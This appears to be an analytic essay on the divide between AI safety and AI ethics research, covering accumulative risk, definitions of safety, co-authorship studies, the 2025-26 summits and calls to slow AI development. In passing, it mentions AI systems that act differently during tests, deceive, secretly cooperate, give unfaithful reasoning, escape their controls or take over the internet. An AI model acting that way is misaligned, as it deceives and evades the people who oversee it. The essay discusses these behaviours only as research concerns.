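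### Explaining a decision and inspecting a machine

Both groups complain that nobody can see how AI systems reach their results, but they want the information for different people. Someone who has been refused a loan needs to know what to do about it. Research on algorithmic recourse offers her a counterfactual, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned $3,000 more". She can act on that, or challenge the decision if the bank has her income wrong. She learns almost nothing from it about how the model works, and it could be true of a model that discriminates against her.

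Mechanistic interpretability tries to give developers a causal account of the computation inside a model, so that they can predict and change its behaviour. A full account of the loan model might run to thousands of pages and still not help the applicant decide whether to reapply. But it could reveal that the model had inferred her race from her postcode, or that it behaves differently during tests. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that deception and some kinds of discrimination both depend on how a system reaches its output, so observing its behaviour may not be enough to detect either.

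*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites interpretability as a method that work on existential risks has already adopted from work on social risks. If so, this inherited technique would be evidence of a common history. But the paper makes this claim in one sentence and does not trace who learned what from whom. Any borrowing would also have come long after AGI-risk researchers had chosen their subject.

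### Could present harms add up to a catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh's main proposal, that present harms could lead to existential catastrophe, would connect the two problems in another way. Most writing on existential risk from AI, including Bostrom's, is about what she calls decisive risk, in which the catastrophe is a single abrupt event. On her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until something it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

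She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Nobody can tell real news from fakes, governments watch everyone, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices are full of security holes. Each of these problems is bearable alone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets crash and people riot. The authorities can't restore order because people don't believe what officials tell them, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

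If catastrophe can build up gradually, it needs different precautions from a sudden one. For a decisive risk, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For an accumulative one, she wants many bodies to watch their own sectors and share what they see, as financial regulators do when they look for weaknesses that could bring down several banks at once.

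She considers the objection that humanity has survived the collapse of civilisations before. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, so a failure in one place can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to be global, but not to expect it to be permanent. The world largely recovered from Covid-19, partly because the same connections let scientists share data and companies ship vaccines. A collapse would be an existential catastrophe only if nobody could rebuild, and the scenario doesn't show why nobody could. A surveillance state that nobody can organise against is a better candidate for an existential catastrophe.

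The typical FAccT harms may also contribute little to the disaster. The scenario includes biological weapons, attacks on power grids and wars, which would be frightening even without biased software. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social risk has existential implications. Distrust is probably the most plausible link, since people whom officials have repeatedly wronged, like the Dutch parents, have good reason not to believe them in an emergency. But a patient who misses out on a nurse because of a badly chosen proxy has a complaint whether or not it makes civilisational collapse more likely, and FAccT researchers may not want her complaint to depend on that link.

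### Should "AI safety" cover every harm?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini suggest treating both subjects as AI safety. On their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The health algorithm, the landlord's chatbot and the system that recognises tests would then be as much safety problems as a rogue superintelligence. Usage has already moved somewhat in this direction. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a 2022 survey widened the scope of safety beyond that of *Concrete Problems* by adding monitoring and systemic effects.

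They compare their definition with two narrower ones. The "Catastrophic Conception" limits AI safety to catastrophic harms from future systems. They think this limit is arbitrary, because most technical safety research consists of experiments on present models, and methods such as interpretability apply to harms of any size. The "Engineering Conception" treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which would leave out Bostrom's philosophical arguments and much of the work on regulation.

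They argue on practical grounds that a field reduces harm most when it chooses projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent. Reserving the name for catastrophes gives some projects an automatic advantage and keeps some experts out of policy discussions. They tell readers who fear that work on catastrophes would be neglected that it would still come first if it deserved to, though they suspect it doesn't.

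The argument is sound, but it doesn't settle how much harm each kind of work would prevent, which is exactly what the two groups disagree about. A committee with one grant to give could unanimously adopt the Safety Conception and still disagree over whether to fund an audit of tenant-screening software or a search for signs of deception in a new model. Similarly, broken legs and cancer both fall under medicine, but they are still different conditions, and hospitals must still decide how to divide their budgets between them.

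A shared name might have more effect on how researchers work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want both kinds of work to appear at the same conferences, and AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. People who study deception by AI could learn from research on misinformation, and people who study abusive language could use mechanistic interpretability. These suggestions are easy to adopt and don't require anyone to change their mind about superintelligence. FAccT researchers might still worry about joining a much better-funded field, since whoever pays for a merged team will have a lot of influence over what it works on.

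Even this broad definition leaves out some of what FAccT researchers do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that questions about power and legitimacy are not naturally questions about reducing harm. A government could use an accurate, well-tested system to decide who gets housing, and people waiting for a home could still object that nobody had asked them whether a machine should decide. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say much the same of accountability, which they regard as mainly a matter of justice for people AI has already harmed.

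## How the two groups relate in 2025 and 2026

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want safety and ethics researchers to work together more. Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how often they already do by looking at who writes papers together. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, they collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "racial bias" and "deepfakes". They then used a language model to discard papers that contained a keyword but were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

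A paper counts as pure safety if it contains only safety keywords, pure ethics if it contains only ethics keywords, and mixed if it contains both. Fewer than one in ten were mixed. The labels are rough. For example, "AI governance" counts towards ethics even in a paper about preventing extinction, and "AI robustness" counts towards safety even in a paper about blurred road signs. The study also leaves out preprints and blogs, which contain a good deal of safety research.

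### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. They report that 83.1% of the links join people in the same group. They also counted the steps between authors, where a co-author is one step away and a co-author's co-author is two. Of the pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were within five steps of each other. When they assigned the group labels at random without changing the network, the figure was 21.5%.

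The 83.1% is hard to interpret as evidence of a deep division, because 51% of the 4,564 authors are themselves mixed. By the study's definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written one of these papers together, since the joint paper would make at least one of them mixed. If only pure authors counted, the figure would have to be 100%. The published percentages are consistent with every author being placed on one side or the other, so Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned each mixed author to the closer side, though the paper doesn't give the rule. If so, many of the collaborations counted as within a group involve people who work on both subjects.

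The method is also partly circular. Two people who write a paper together share its keywords, so they tend to get the same label. If each has two papers and one is joint, half the evidence for both labels comes from the same text. Random labels remove this similarity along with any real preference for collaborators from one's own group, so comparing the actual labels with random ones doesn't show how much of the 83.1% is due to preference.

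The five-step figure is better evidence, but the study's appendix makes it less striking. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were within five steps of each other, so an ethics researcher was more likely to be that close to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Ethics researchers seem to work in many small teams that rarely overlap, which would leave them far from nearly everyone. Within seven steps, the difference between cross-group pairs and the average for same-group pairs was no longer statistically significant.

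Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the groups depends on a few brokers. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 45 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random, the figure is still 52.9%. In any network where a few people have far more co-authors than everyone else, most paths run through those few, whatever the people at either end work on. Removing the 100 best-connected authors destroys the paths through the top 1% whether the labels are real or random.

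The groups are probably somewhat separate, but less so than the headline figure suggests. Even a perfect measurement of their separation would not show that they had separate origins, because related fields can lose contact, as psychology largely has with philosophy. The network also begins in 2020, after both groups had formed.

### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for signs that people in the two fields work on the same problems even if they never meet. They examined the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers collected up to July 2025, about half from each field. One of the two researchers labelled every paper with the risks it discusses and the remedies it proposes.

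Some topics belong almost entirely to one field. Only ethics papers included much discussion of software that manages workers, data collected without consent, or people who have no way to challenge an automated decision. Nearly all the discussion of AI systems that improve themselves, secretly cooperate with each other, or write out reasoning that doesn't reflect how they reached their answer was in safety papers. Safety papers also hardly ever involve the people a system affects, which fits the difference in method that Bo and colleagues described.

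Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven kinds of risk that both fields study, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak regulation and deliberate misuse. But researchers in the two fields often study the same topic for different purposes, as with explanations of how a model works. When they study models that anyone can download, ethics researchers mainly ask who is responsible for them, while safety researchers ask what a criminal could do with them.

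Papers on AI safety and AI ethics are becoming more alike. A program converted each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists, and the average similarity between the two fields rose over the years. Most of the change was in safety papers, which came to resemble the average ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be responsible, because they make everyone's prose sound the same. That is probably not the whole explanation, since such tools should also have made ethics papers more like safety papers. Safety researchers may have changed their subject. A paper about what a chatbot tells its users shares many more words with one about unfair hiring than a paper about a robot in a simulated maze does.

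Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also distinguish four ways in which people deal with the quarrel:

- *Radical confrontation*: each side tries to discredit the other. This can expose whose evidence people take seriously, but it often turns into insults that put newcomers off.
- *Disengagement*: researchers refuse to discuss the disagreement, perhaps by saying that they only do technical work.
- *Compartmentalised coexistence*: the groups share a conference or committee but divide the work, one taking fairness and the other alignment. Problems that involve both can then get lost.
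- *Critical bridging*: they say openly where they disagree, and work together on particular problems where they can.

They favour critical bridging, which starts from shared problems rather than shared values. They admit that this leaves out irreconcilable goals, and that confrontation may sometimes be better, for instance when a compromise would only help a company look responsible. They also do not settle what to do when the two fields recommend opposite measures, as might happen over whether to publish a powerful model.

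### A joint association, and governments that lost interest in both

The most deliberate attempt to bridge the two groups is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which Stuart Russell helped to found and which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Roytburg and Miller, whose study appeared in its proceedings in July 2026, praise the association but complain that its call for papers still puts safety and ethics in separate tracks. This separation is close to what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mean by "compartmentalised coexistence".

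Roytburg and Miller suggest conference sessions that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields. This would certainly improve the co-authorship figures, though researchers could meet the requirement by listing a co-author who contributed little. They also propose joint benchmarks, which would be more demanding. A model would have to resist people who try to trick it into ignoring its restrictions and also treat different groups fairly, so a developer could not pass by doing well on only one.

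Governments were moving away from both subjects. A few days after the association's first meeting, France held an AI Action Summit, the successor to the safety summit at Bletchley Park. Its agenda covered jobs, innovation, culture and AI in the public interest, along with trust and international governance. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about the opportunities of AI rather than its safety. About sixty countries signed a statement calling for inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity because it paid too little attention to the risks of more powerful AI.

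Later that week, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The new name dropped "safety", a term AGI-risk researchers had spent years making respectable, but most of their work continued, and the institute later set up a fund for alignment research. FAccT researchers fared worse, since the announcement explicitly ruled out a focus on bias, their main subject.

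The next summit, called "AI Impact", took place in New Delhi in February 2026. The Indian government organised it around people, planet and progress, and made safe and trusted AI one of seven themes. Others included skills, inclusion and access to computing power. Inclusion mostly meant giving more people access to AI. FAccT researchers also care about people who have AI used on them against their wishes, such as a benefits claimant who would rather have an official decide her case than a program.

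Few people seem to think the summits have been enough. Xue Lan, who chairs China's expert committee on AI governance, called international efforts, including the British and Indian summits, "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reports that he blamed US-China tension and uncertainty about the risks.

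### The calls to slow down

By the summer of 2026, much of the demand for restraint came from inside the AI companies. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement asking the American government to help develop ways to slow AI down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause other advanced AI development until a new regulator had written safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison under the proposal (Euronews, 2026).

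Five days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) found executives and researchers who no longer believed they could safely slow the race on their own and wanted outsiders to impose restraint on everyone.

Amodei responded on 12 September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI* summarises his three steps as independent evaluation of advanced models, coordination between the leading companies, and international cooperation. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Altman and Musk agreed with him within a day. President Trump called the fears exaggerated.

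Timnit Gebru, the founder of DAIR, won a 2026 Right Livelihood Award, often called the alternative Nobel. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that Musk, Altman and Amodei were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should have been discussing how unreliable these systems were. She accused them of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws. She called this "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry was gaining control of the rules that should restrain it.

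Emily Bender criticised the press and, as Prospect quotes her, "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Journalists ignored critics of the industry or treated them as the designated sceptics. The AI Now Institute had made a similar argument before the crisis. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments", because companies that promise it can present every objection as an obstacle to something far more important.

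Gebru's charge applies to part of Amodei's plan. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that he wanted antitrust exemptions so that the leading companies could agree on a pace of development. Companies that jointly set the pace for everyone could easily keep out newcomers. Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher who co-founded the AI company Adaption, also made this objection in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, where she said the debate was really about "who gets to dictate who slows down".

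The charge is much less convincing against Sanders and Casar, because a company trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to ask for a ban on its main ambition, enforced by prison sentences. Gebru seems to have a different complaint about Sanders. According to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, an Argentine summary of her views, she thinks politicians rely on company press releases instead of asking independent mathematicians, and so write bad laws in a hurry. Her complaint could be right even if the laws hurt the companies.

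One of Amodei's steps was to propose giving outside evaluators nearly the same access to models as employees have, and Altman promised to do the same. This should have appealed to FAccT researchers, because nobody who audited COMPAS had comparable access. But an evaluator looking for agents that escape their controls does not have to check whether the same model rejects tenants because of their names. Evaluators invited by a company also depend on its goodwill. Gebru's preference for existing laws therefore makes sense, because people can sue a company without its permission.

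Gebru continued her criticism through the autumn. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, an interview introduced by Duran (2026) in November, she described the environmental damage done by data centres she considers largely unnecessary. She later told CNN that treating AI mainly as a matter of national security does not help society. Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* explains her worry that this framing removes decisions about AI from public debate. The renaming of the British institute is a good example of what she fears.

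Late that month Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, added to the industry's warnings, announcing that "superintelligence is arriving" and saying people should not accept handing society over to it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari replied by demanding a pause and a ban on superintelligence before 2027.

### How broad should the movement be?

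Other groups have joined the two in the debate over AI. *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a September 2026 guide from Texas Public Radio, also describes people who want to speed AI up, nationalists who want to beat China, and right-wing populists who fear for jobs, children and religion. That month Sanders shared a platform with one of the populists, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington.

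Sanders and Bannon both wanted the government to restrain AI companies, but they disagreed about how. Sanders asked for an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted slower development and a national regulator, and proposed to cut China off from American AI altogether. Stix and Maas had hoped that people could support the same policy for different reasons. The assembly shows how hard that can be once the policy is specific, because the United States can't easily negotiate a treaty with China while cutting it off from American AI.

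AGI-risk researchers had argued since the spring over whether to join such coalitions. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that a protest outside Anthropic's office in March drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly white men. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks the movement needs people who care about jobs, surveillance and data centres, because Congress will listen to whoever is organised. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, agrees that campaigners should take "side roads" to reach their goal. Yudkowsky, who for years saw little point in persuading the general public, met Sanders in February.

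Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, expects a broad movement to lose its purpose. He argues that groups campaigning on data centres or child safety have more members and stronger lobbies, so legislators who have to drop something will drop measures against extinction risk. He also thinks that the safety movement's best asset is the credibility of its experts, which it could lose by backing popular but poor policies. His argument reverses the older complaint that attention to future harms distracts from present ones.

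Some evidence already supports Leicht's view. In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop building data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its profits and keep electricity bills down. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* observes that Sanders talked at length about extinction when he introduced the bill. Ocasio-Cortez did not, and used the word "existential" for deepfakes, immigration raids and the price of electricity. The article calls AI safety "a very junior partner" in the coalition. But McCoy could answer that extinction already comes last among the public's worries about AI, so the movement has little to lose by finding allies.

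FAccT researchers don't have the leading role either. Crowds protest about lost jobs, higher bills and danger to children, but rarely about false positive rates. People who face discrimination by software often don't know that a program has rejected them, which makes them difficult to organise.

Some AGI-risk researchers now use present harms to make their own case. On the panel that Sanders convened in April, Max Tegmark described meeting Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. On the same panel, Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, traced all 94 types of threat in his institute's benchmark to human behaviour recorded in the training data. "AI is a mirror," he said, as Broadband Breakfast reports. FAccT researchers have made much the same point about racism in data for years.

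Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, also look for common ground without accepting the argument about superintelligence. In an essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say they think warnings of imminent extinction are sincere but mistaken, and make good safety policy harder to achieve. This contradicts Gebru less than it seems to, because Amodei could honestly fear superintelligence and still propose rules that happen to suit Anthropic.

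Narayanan and Kapoor credit effective altruists for insisting that the world prepare for pandemics. A 2019 report estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries, but governments did not spend that much even after Covid-19. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about cyberattacks, because insurers refuse to cover the worst ones and security experts rarely study how failures could spread across the whole internet. They even take seriously Amodei's claim that swarms of agents might take over the internet. They also count the slow decay of institutions as a risk, such as newspapers losing readers to chatbots, and cite Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk.

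Their main complaint is about what gets noticed. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July produced a few headlines, while Coxon's resignation in September produced far more. They explain this by distinguishing concern from salience. Many Americans tell pollsters they are worried about AI, but only about half a percent name it, or computers in general, as the country's most important problem. They think it takes something as frightening as extinction to get wide attention.

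That supports the critics who say talk of extinction gets too much attention, but Narayanan and Kapoor did not count articles. Coxon's resignation may also have drawn attention to the more ordinary story. Texas Public Radio's guide, prompted by his resignation, explains the attack on Hugging Face near the top.
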